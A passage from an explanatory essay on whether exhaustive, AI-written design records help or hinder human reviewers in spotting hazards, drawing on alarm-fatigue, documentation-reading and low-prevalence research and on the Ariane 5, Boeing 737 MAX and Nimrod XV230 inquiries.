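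The two problems can occur together. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified to the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators who see that many on an ordinary day have good reason to stop noticing them. On the day of the accident, more than 100 others lit up.

Accurate documentation can cause alarm fatigue even though an entry that describes a harmless decision doesn't claim that anything is wrong, because fatigue depends on what people have learned to expect. Suppose that seven of the pump controller's 3,500 entries describe hazards, a base rate of one in 500. A reviewer who has read 300 harmless entries has good reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too, and may read it less carefully. More time would do little to help, because the reviewer would still have little reason to suspect the next entry.

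Warnings inside the record, such as the severity ratings from Wu's tool, could cause the usual kind of alarm fatigue. If an AI agent rated 500 of the 3,500 entries as severe as a precaution, and all seven hazards were among them, 493 of its warnings would be false alarms. The reviewers would have a shorter list to read but would soon stop taking it seriously.

### Operators have minutes and reviewers have weeks

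The obvious objection is that reviewers don't face the time pressure of a control room. At Milford Haven, an alarm arrived every 2.4 seconds while the plant was heading for an explosion. A reviewer can reread a passage, look something up, ask the designer a question or take time to think. Reviewers can also ask for more time, and delaying the approval of a pump is much easier than stopping a refinery during an emergency.

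Three weeks of eight-hour days give one reviewer 120 hours, or about two minutes for each of the 3,500 entries. That is roughly 50 times as long as the operators had for each alarm, but an alarm is only a few words. If each entry is 500 words long, two minutes is just enough to read it at normal speed, with no time left to judge whether it describes something dangerous. A lone reviewer who tried to read everything would therefore be overloaded as the operators were, though more slowly. Several reviewers sharing the entries would be less overloaded, or not overloaded at all.

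Alarm floods therefore suggest that people who are short of time need to know what is important, and that someone has to work this out before time runs short. They are weak evidence that people can't review long documents. At Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, the operators had to sort their alarms during the emergency. The professionals in Buddaraju's experiment had labels prepared in advance, and they used them well.

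Reviewers are worse off than operators in one respect, because nobody has chosen which entries in an exhaustive record they should see. Someone decided that each alarm was worth an operator's attention, even if they chose too many alarms. Most entries in the record would fail HSE's test if engineers applied it to documents, because entries such as the colour of a warning label don't require a reviewer to do anything.

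An alarm also refers to something that is happening. When a level alarm sounds, the liquid is too high, and the operator only has to believe the alarm. A reviewer who reads entry 2,140 of the pump's record has to imagine a broken gauge, a half-full tank and a pump that keeps running to see the danger, even though all three are working normally at the time.

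## Do people read long specifications and notice what matters in them?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still fail to open a document, or read it and miss the hazard it describes. Researchers have studied both failures, but seldom in people who approve designs. Software engineers are the closest group that researchers have studied much. They understand design documents and work on the systems those documents describe.

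### What engineers open, trust and skip

Lethbridge, Singer and Forward (2003), in *How Software Engineers Use Documentation*, combined interviews at 13 workplaces, a study of a large telecommunications company and a survey of 48 people. At the telecommunications company, 6% of engineers said they spent considerable time reading documentation, while 50% said the same of source code. The researchers also watched engineers there at work, one for 14 weeks and nine for an hour each, and logged 357 events. Engineers consulted documentation in 12 of those events, about 3%.

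Distrust is one reason. About two-thirds of the survey's respondents agreed that documentation is always out of date. More than 20 years later, *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) claims, without measuring it, that a design document is obsolete by the third "sprint" (a block of work that usually lasts a few weeks) and that nobody trusts it afterwards. *Software Documentation*, by Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues, also lists obsolete and ambiguous content among the usual faults.

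An AI agent that updated the design record with every change would remove this reason for not reading. The survey offers some evidence that engineers would then read more. Those who thought their low-level design documents were accurate tended to consult them more often, with a correlation of 0.58 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). For specifications, the correlation was only 0.03, so engineers who trusted them consulted them about as often as those who didn't. These figures are rough because the survey had fewer than 50 respondents.

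Engineers also made complaints to Lethbridge and colleagues that would apply even to accurate documentation. They said that systems often have too much of it, and that useful content can be so hard to find that people may not try. The engineers kept short items up to date, such as code comments and notes on fixed bugs, but neglected large, complex specifications.

They also valued documents more for general understanding than for detail. In the survey, 61% rated the available documentation effective for learning a system, but only 32% rated it effective for finding in-depth information. In interviews, engineers were more inclined to trust documents that were more abstract. The pump controller's entry 2,140, on the failed level gauge, is the kind of detail that such readers leave for later.

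Testers may be a better comparison, since they look for ways a program can go wrong. In *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021), developers used documentation to get an initial understanding of the program, and returned to it mostly when they didn't know what the program should do in a particular case. The paper also includes a survey, in which 56% said they frequently or always used documentation as their main source for testing, and 20% said they rarely or never did.

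One developer in the study was very experienced but had done little testing. He read the documentation thoroughly, and where it didn't cover a case, he assumed that whatever the program did was correct. Most survey respondents said they rarely or never do this. An exhaustive record would have covered those cases, but he might still have reached the wrong result. If he tested the pump with a dead gauge, the controller would keep using the last valid reading, the record would list this as the intended behaviour, and the test would pass.

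People also overstate how much they read, which makes surveys a poor guide. *How Developers Use API Documentation* (Meng et al., 2019) warns that most research on how programmers use instructions for software components relies on self-reports. *Mapping the Information Journey* (2023) adds that researchers still lack a general picture of how developers use different kinds of documents. The 3% figure comes from direct observation, but the engineers observed could open the code instead, and their job was to change the system. Reviewers often have only the documents, which they are there to judge, so they surely read a good deal more.

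### Absurd clauses in terms of service

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested whether people read terms of service by hiding outrageous clauses in them. The study asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The terms said that NameDrop would share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. Reading the terms should have taken about 16 minutes, but the students took 51 seconds on average, and half took 14 seconds or less. Of the students, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

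In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022), the same researchers repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, but asked for a kidney instead of a child. When participants were invited to describe any concerns, four mentioned the kidney. 37 people had kept the terms open for at least five minutes, so at least 33 of them did not mention it. Some may have noticed the clause and taken it for a joke, and others may have left the page open while doing something else.

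These experiments also hint at how a document's length affects reading. The older participants saw two documents of different lengths, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite an experiment by Steinfeld (2016) in which people saw a much shorter one. The table compares the average time people spent on each document with the time needed to read it at 238 words a minute, the average speed Brysbaert reports.

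| Document | Words | Time needed | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy statement (Steinfeld) | 451 | 2 minutes | about 1 minute |
| NameDrop's terms of service | 4,741 | 20 minutes | 81 seconds |
| NameDrop's privacy policy | 7,727 | 32 minutes | 70 seconds |

People spent about a minute on each document, although the longest had 17 times as many words as the shortest. In that time, they could have read about half of the short statement but less than 4% of the privacy policy. The comparison is loose because Steinfeld tested different people, and the privacy policy figure covers only the 112 participants who chose to open it. Still, the pattern is similar in open-source code review, where longer changes drew no more comments than shorter ones.

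People read even less outside experiments. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also cite a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) that tracked more than 48,000 users of software companies' websites. Fewer than 0.2% opened the terms, and the people who opened them stayed on the page for about 30 seconds.

### Changes in annual reports

Investors have a much better reason to read than people joining a social network. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish annual and quarterly reports on their business, finances and risks, and these reports are long. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) used the complete history of these reports to measure how much each company changed their language and construction over time. It also calculated what an investor would have earned by holding shares in companies whose reports changed little and betting against companies whose reports changed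 a lot.

The strategy earned up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) more than its risk would explain. The changes also predicted later earnings, news and bankruptcies. But share prices did not react when the companies published the reports. If enough investors had noticed and understood the changes, prices would have adjusted then, leaving little for the strategy to earn. Cohen and colleagues therefore infer that investors were not paying attention.

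This is stronger evidence than the experiments with NameDrop, because the documents were real and the readers stood to lose money. But share prices measure what investors do collectively, so some may have spotted the changes and traded too little to move the price. We also can't tell from the study whether the rest didn't read the changes or read them carefully without seeing what they implied.

The information was also hard to see in any single report. A paragraph about a lawsuit may look routine until the reader checks last year's report and finds that the paragraph is new. The danger of the fast inlet valve is hidden in the same way, but investors know which two documents to compare. A reviewer can do the same when a company modifies an existing pump, but not when the design is new, because there is no earlier record.

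### Hundreds of side effects on one label

The printed information that comes with a medicine is closer to exhaustive documentation, because it is meant to list every harm that might matter. In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidelines to discourage "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event, no matter how infrequent or minor". Psychiatric News reported that Duke and colleagues tried to find out whether the guidelines had worked. They downloaded 5,602 drug labels in December 2009 and used a program to extract the adverse reactions from each.

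The median label listed 49 different reactions, and the average was about 70. Eighty-four labels listed more than 300, and the longest list had 525. Newer medicines had significantly more than older ones, and the 200 most commonly dispensed medicines had more than the rest. Duke and colleagues concluded that the guidelines did not appear to have reduced "overwarning".

A likely reason is that a company risks a lawsuit if it leaves out a reaction that later harms someone, but loses almost nothing by adding a minor one. An AI agent told to leave nothing out would have a similar bias, because omitting a decision would violate its instructions and including a trivial one would not.

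Duke and colleagues counted reactions but did not test whether doctors overlooked the serious ones. In a commentary on the study, two pharmacists, Cheng and Guglielmo, asked for research linking labels to what health workers understand from them. The UCSF School of Pharmacy, where both worked, described their article as a call to prioritise the warnings.

Drug labels already sort adverse reactions by severity. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* (Wu, Ingle and colleagues, 2019) explains that a label has three main sections for them. The most severe should go in a boxed warning, the next in a section on warnings and precautions, and the mildest in a general list. A doctor with one minute can read the box, so a label with 525 reactions may do little harm if its writers put the dangerous ones in the right section. They can use trials and reports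 from patients to decide which those are, but the pump's designer has no such reports for a pump that nobody has used yet.

### Why people miss rare things even when they look

A conscientious reviewer who reads all 3,500 entries of the pump's record may still miss some of the seven that describe hazards, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare than when it is common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

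Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for forbidden objects in images of bags, in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets the volunteers missed roughly quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

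Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The pump's record has two hazards per 1,000 entries, so its reviewer faces similar odds. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of an urban hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read just those 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in their normal work and 12% in the session, where half the cases had cancer.

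The images were the same, so the difference came from how the radiologists searched or what they were willing to call suspicious. People who almost always answer "nothing here" may begin to give that answer sooner, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report something so unusual.

More time does not obviously help. Radiologists can look at an image for as long as they like, whereas older studies of watchkeeping used brief signals. Wolfe and colleagues later tested seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one raised the detection of rare targets. It mixed in bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, still describes the effect as stubborn and notes that drivers, too,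 are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices didn't miss more targets when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was easy and people made few errors of any kind. If so, the effect may matter less for obvious hazards, such as the failed level gauge, than for subtle ones, such as the fast valve.

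A more basic doubt is how much of the problem exhaustive documentation causes. In the earlier table of invented figures, the human team's record was a tenth as long as the AI's and included 40% of the hazards. For the pump, that would mean about three hazards in 350 entries, or 0.8%, compared with 0.2% in the AI agent's record. Hazards are rare in both, whereas the experiments mostly compare rare targets with common ones. Reviewers of ordinary records probably suffer from the low-prevalence effect already, and it isn't clear how much worse they would do at 0.2% than at 0.8%.

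Even in their normal work, the radiologists found 70% of the cancers, because they looked at every image. A reviewer who has time for only 6% of the entries will miss far more hazards by skipping entries than by expecting few hazards in the ones they read. These experiments all used images or road scenes. A reader has to find a hazard in a document by working out consequences rather than spotting a shape, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

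### How true details weaken a warning

Length can also do harm inside a single entry. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to make predictions about strangers from short descriptions. People made fairly extreme predictions from a revealing fact alone, but more moderate ones when the researchers added true details that had no bearing on the question. People seem to judge how well the whole description fits a type, so every ordinary detail makes the stranger look more ordinary.

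Suppose entry 2,140 were a single sentence stating what the controller does when the level gauge fails. A pump engineer would probably rate the risk of an overflow as high. Now suppose the AI agent adds 20 accurate sentences about the gauge's manufacturer, measuring range, calibration, cable and waterproof housing. None of them concerns what happens after the gauge fails, but they make the gauge sound good and carefully chosen, so the engineer may rate the risk as moderate. This could happen with text like the AI-written drug summaries, which include recipes for buffer solutions.

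Later experiments suggest that responsibility and training do not remove the effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) told some participants that they would have to justify their predictions. These participants thought harder about all the information, including the irrelevant details, which weakened their judgements more than those of the other participants. Hackenbrack (1992) asked professional auditors to judge the risk of fraud in a company's accounts. Their judgements also became less extreme when irrelevant facts accompanied the relevant ones.

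How strongly the effect applies to a design record is less clear. People in an experiment may reasonably assume that the researchers gave them each detail for a reason. A reviewer who knows that an AI agent records everything has no reason to assume this, and may find irrelevant details easier to ignore. But some details that look irrelevant do matter, such as the length of the pipeline, so a reviewer can't safely ignore them all.

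Triage could save reading time by taking the engineer straight to entry 2,140, but it wouldn't fix dilution, because the 20 extra sentences would still be there. The designer would have to move them elsewhere, or at least put the important sentence first.

### Would paid reviewers do better?

The experiments with terms of service reveal little about how much a reviewer would read. People who join a social network like NameDrop can't negotiate its terms and expect them to resemble those of every other website, so skipping them is fairly sensible. Reviewers, however, are paid to read, and may have to explain themselves if a pump they approved floods a depot with petrol.

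The other evidence is harder to dismiss because investors had their own or their clients' money at stake, radiologists were responsible for patients' lives, and the engineers at the telecommunications company were doing their jobs. Each group still ignored or missed something that mattered. But investors can choose among thousands of companies and don't need to read any one report closely, while a reviewer has a single design to approve. Radiologists are the closest match to design reviewers because they must examine every case and are accountable for the result, and they found most of the cancers.

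Incentives seem to help people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, and people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when rewards and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence. Reviewers would probably miss a smaller share of hazards if they were paid to find them, but still a larger share than if hazards were common. Tetlock and Boettger's result suggests that holding people responsible could even make dilution worse.

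None of these studies varies the length of a design document and counts how many planted hazards experts find, which is the most direct way to measure how length affects review. An experiment could do this using three versions of the pump's record, with 100, 500 and 3,500 entries and the same seven hazards in each. Some hazards would appear in one entry, like the failed gauge, and others would depend on two, like the valve and the pipeline. Each pump engineer would review one version. Half would have three weeks whatever the length, and the other half would have time in proportion to the number of entries.

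If the engineers given time in proportion to the record's length found as many hazards in the longest record as in the shortest, then length does harm only by taking up time, and a company could solve the problem by paying for more review hours. If they found fewer, part of the harm would come from hazards being rare or from distant entries being hard to connect, and extra hours would improve safety less than the company expected.

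## When approvers missed hazards, was the volume of paperwork to blame?

Accident inquiries resemble the task of approving a design from its documents more closely than most experiments do. The approvers were professionals and the hazards were real. Investigators also worked out later who had written what and who had read it. Three well-documented cases are the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006, and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. All three projects produced a great deal of paperwork. Whether its volume was to blame depends on whether the documents mentioned the hazard, whether the approvers read about it, and whether a shorter file would have changed anything.

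### The number that did not fit

On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the failure to a number that had grown too large.

The rocket had two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, which measured its position and movement. Both ran the same software, taken almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. The software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't go above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and after about 37 seconds the value exceeded the limit.

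Programmers can protect a conversion like this, for example by having the software substitute the largest permitted value. This conversion had no protection, so it caused an error, and the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply against the oncoming air that it broke up.

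The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause such an error, including this conversion, and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable uses computing time, and they had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, so they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the requirements for the reference system, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

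The rocket didn't need the calculation at that point, because it serves to align the unit before launch and its results are meaningless after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it run on for a while so that they could resume an interrupted countdown without a fresh alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's different launch sequence made the feature useless, but the project kept it so that the new rocket would have the same software as the earlier ones.

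### Why outside reviewers did not see the assumption

Partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided to leave horizontal bias unprotected, so the decision was known within the project. But the board found no reference in the code to the reasons for it. The board concluded that, given how much documentation any industrial project has, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

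Of the three cases, this one most closely matches the doubt about exhaustive documentation. The engineers made the decision openly, for reasons they believed. Lions wrote in his foreword that the documents demonstrated the programme's high quality, and he cited their "completeness and traceability". Even so, an outsider could fail to learn that the safety of the flight depended on one value staying small.

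However, the board's remark is an inference about how such files work. The board did not describe a reviewer who had searched for the assumption and failed to find it, or estimate how many pages stood in the way. It also found that the partners who agreed to leave the variable unprotected had missed the danger. They already knew what an outsider would have had to find in the documents, but did not connect it with the new rocket's trajectory, so a shorter file might not have helped them. The board did recommend bringing in people from outside the project to review specifications, code and the documents that justify them. An outsider might have asked a question that the insiders had stopped asking, but we can't tell whether it would have been the right one in 1996.

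The specification also omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory and the conditions under which the reference system would stop working, both of which a reviewer needed. Lions thought that a statement of such limits should be mandatory for critical equipment, and that it would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. This is a point in favour of exhaustive documentation, because an AI agent that recorded every decision would have noted the largest value the conversion could handle, and a tool like Wu's would have attached the note to the relevant line of code. But someone would still have had to compare a limit inside one component with the flight path of the whole rocket, much as the pump's reviewer had to compare a valve with a pipeline.

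At least five decisions combined to destroy the rocket. The engineers left the variable unprotected, kept the alignment running after lift-off, omitted the trajectory from the specification, made the processor shut down after any error, and gave the standby unit the same software as the active one. Checking every set of five decisions in a large record would be even less practical than checking every pair.

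But reviewers didn't have to find the whole combination, because a different choice on almost any one of the five could have saved the flight. A reviewer who had objected only to a function running when it had no purpose would have prevented the accident without knowing anything about number formats. The board's first recommendation was to switch the alignment off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it. When a hazard arises from several decisions, there may therefore be several that would prevent it if changed, and a reviewer can find some of them in a single entry. To that extent, the earlier count of 200 million pairs overstates the difficulty of the reviewer's task.

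Testing could also have caught the fault. The engineers had planned to include the real reference systems in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. Lions thought their technical arguments were valid, but that it was risky to assume the units needed no further checking. A separate ground test, with simulated signals from the expected flight, would have exposed the failure. The board therefore blamed inadequate analysis and testing as well as the reviews. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) disputes the board's emphasis on poor software engineering and looks for the real causes in the engineering of the system as a whole. Neither account treats the volume of documents as the main cause.

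### How MCAS grew

The Boeing 737 MAX descends from an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessors' and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

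MCAS took this angle from a single sensor, and a faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, and 346 people died in total.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which a test pilot gradually tightens a turn. The first version acted only when there was both a steep angle and strong acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Strong acceleration does not occur in slow flight, so Boeing also dropped that condition, and one wrong reading of the angle was then enough to set MCAS off.

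After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In a covering letter, its chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that MCAS had changed from a "relatively benign" system into "a much more aggressive" one. He asked whether poor communication was partly why the certification process had not dealt with the possible consequences.

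### Scattered documents and missing ones

The specialists found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. This omission and the "extensive and fragmented documentation" made it difficult to judge whether Boeing had fully shown that the aircraft met the requirements. The specialists knew which function to look for and what it had done, and they spent two weeks studying documents that Boeing held. An FAA engineer who read some of the same documents before the crashes, with no particular reason to worry about MCAS, would probably have found the task harder.

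"Extensive" and "fragmented" describe different faults. A long document that traced MCAS from the sensor to the stabiliser, and then to what the pilots would see and do, might have taken a day to read, but it would have put the necessary facts together. Ten short documents from different teams could each be clear and still leave the reader to piece those facts together. On this evidence, fragmentation was at least as harmful as length. An exhaustive record with one entry for each decision would be long, and also fragmented unless its author connected the entries.

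The certification rules made it easier to overlook such connections. A company that modifies a certified aircraft must show only that the changed parts and the areas they affect meet the applicable rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, how systems interact, or how people respond to them. Reviewers could therefore have followed the procedure fully and still missed how MCAS had changed. The review's members recommended that authorities evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its crew.

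Other failures had little to do with the volume of paperwork. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the low-speed change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The US House transportation committee found that a Boeing pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

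The FAA never received the document showing the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so its reviewers could not have overlooked it. Access to a complete and current record of Boeing's decisions would have given them that information. This part of the case therefore supports the optimist's view that exhaustive documentation can help reviewers find hazards.

Another problem is delegation, in which the FAA allows selected employees of a manufacturer to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The specialists found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Delegation is connected with volume, because an agency that can't check everything has to leave some checking to others. But the FAA could have kept the review of MCAS for its own engineers if it had understood how powerful the system was.

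The specialists also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work. The House committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived such pressure. If someone reads a passage and understands the danger but is afraid to object, the failure is in acting, the step of the four that a shorter document would not help.

The investigators did not estimate how much each of these problems contributed. A well-organised account of MCAS could have prevented the crashes only if Boeing had kept it up to date and sent it to an engineer with the time and authority to object.

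### The fuel and the hot pipe

XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and collected in a compartment next to a fuel tank, where it met a pipe carrying air from the engines at about 400 degrees. The crew couldn't reach the compartment, and it had no automatic fire extinguisher.

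The manufacturer created this hazard in three steps over about 20 years. It fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, added a branch to supply a cooling system in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The danger is not hard to explain to someone who can see all the parts together. According to Army Technology, George Baber, the officer who had led the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, told the inquest that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

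The ministry had recently paid for a safety case that should have contained this observation. A safety case is a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and Baber's team carried out the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

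Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the safety case had taken four years, cost several hundred thousand pounds and produced a large amount of paper. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

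The paperwork had large gaps. According to the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. The two groups overlapped, and hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, was in both.

The file listed the fatal hazard as H73, but BAE Systems had not properly assessed it. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of them. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave both groups the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team later went through the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

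### A bad file as well as a long one

The Nimrod's safety case was neither accurate nor written entirely in good faith, so it can't show what happens when honest reviewers face a large amount of accurate detail. Haddon-Cave called it "riddled with errors". He found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Under that assumption, they could easily have missed the same fire hazard while writing a 20-page safety case.

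Haddon-Cave did see length as part of a wider problem. Bureaucratic length was the first of a dozen shortcomings his review listed in military safety cases in general. Consultants filled the documents with repetition and impenetrable detail, often to justify their invoices or to give a report what he called a "thud factor". He also complained that safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. An exhaustive design record could easily have the same fault.

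Most of the other complaints were about who wrote the documents and why. Many of the consultants had little practical knowledge of the aircraft, and some may never have seen one. They described each aircraft as it was designed and ignored its age. They also set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. An AI agent that designed the system itself and documented it honestly could avoid several of these faults and still produce a document with too much in it.

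Reviewers were also short of time for reasons unrelated to the file. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes years of budget cuts and reorganisations at the ministry. The organisation that supported military equipment had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures had distracted Baber and a colleague from the safety case, and that this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

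Halving a reviewer's time does the same harm as doubling the length of the file, because both halve the time for each page. The cuts therefore don't rule out volume as a cause, but a team with fewer distractions might have reviewed the same file much better.

The chapter also includes a warning that failed for a different reason. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet reported low staffing and declining experience, and warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. In the notes of a meeting about the report, these concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Somebody had evidently read the warning but didn't believe it, and a shorter report would probably not have persuaded them.

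### How a thick file can reassure people who haven't read it

A long file can also do harm by making people confident without informing them. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", meaning a concern with documents at the expense of actual safety. In his speech, he described safety cases that had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. People can be reassured just by knowing that specialists spent four years on a file, regardless of its contents.

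Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, examined this kind of failure in past accidents. They use "probative blindness" to describe safety work that gives people more confidence than its ability to reveal danger justifies. One way to recognise it is to ask whether the work would have produced a different result if the system had been dangerous. If not, a favourable result is no evidence of safety, however much effort went into the work.

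A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an official is 90% sure that an aircraft is safe, then receives a safety case that took four years to write and concludes that the aircraft is safe. Suppose its authors would always reach this conclusion about a safe aircraft, and would reach it about a dangerous one 95% of the time because they assume from the start that the aircraft is safe. By Bayes' rule, the official should now be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 90.5%, sure, which is half a percentage point more than before.

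If more sceptical authors would clear a dangerous aircraft only 10% of the time, the same conclusion should raise the official's confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 98.9%. The number of pages affects either result only if longer documents make the authors or reviewers more likely to detect a dangerous aircraft.

An AI agent can write an accurate, exhaustive record without claiming that the system is safe, but a reviewer may still feel reassured because the agent documented everything. That reviewer makes the same mistake as the Nimrod's approvers, even though the agent's entries are true. The pump's record would have 3,500 entries whether the pump was safe or dangerous, so its length is not evidence of either.

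False assurance can also pass from one approver to the next. On the Nimrod, the ministry relied on BAE Systems to do the analysis and on QinetiQ to check it, but QinetiQ's representatives signed without reading it. The handover took place during a PowerPoint presentation. Each signature made the file look more thoroughly checked to anyone who saw it later. A longer file makes it seem more reasonable for an approver to assume that someone else was responsible for reading it.

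Audits don't necessarily prevent this. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process more than whether the argument was right. Witnesses at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash made the same complaint about the railways. Major Holden, a former inspector, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Ariane board also had this problem in mind when it asked reviewers to consider the substance of arguments, not just confirm that the checks had been done.

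In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist who has led inquiries into food poisoning, compared the Nimrod's file with a butcher's hygiene plan that was untrue and whose faults inspectors had missed. In both cases, the existence of the right document reassured the people who were supposed to check the conditions it described.

Diagrams can have a similar effect. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes and arrows break the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and the evidence for each. Haddon-Cave said he had seen such diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also cited Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, whose list of traps for authors included substituting a mass of detail for a convincing argument and dazzling readers with complicated, colourful diagrams.

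*Safety clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) examines procedures, documents and activities that organisations maintain in the name of safety but that don't make the work itself safer. It argues, plausibly, that clutter builds up because adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. Managers look careful when they add a form, and may be blamed for the next accident if they remove one. Drug companies have the same incentive to list every side effect. AI makes it even easier to add material, although an accurate entry about a pump isn't clutter if it later helps an engineer repair the pump.

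The evidence for false assurance comes mostly from inquiries and professional experience. Haddon-Cave, Kelly and Pennington did not measure whether people trust a thick file more than a thin one. A one-page certificate can also mislead people. A long file probably adds to the problem because it looks like the result of hard work and is harder to check, but how much it adds is unknown.

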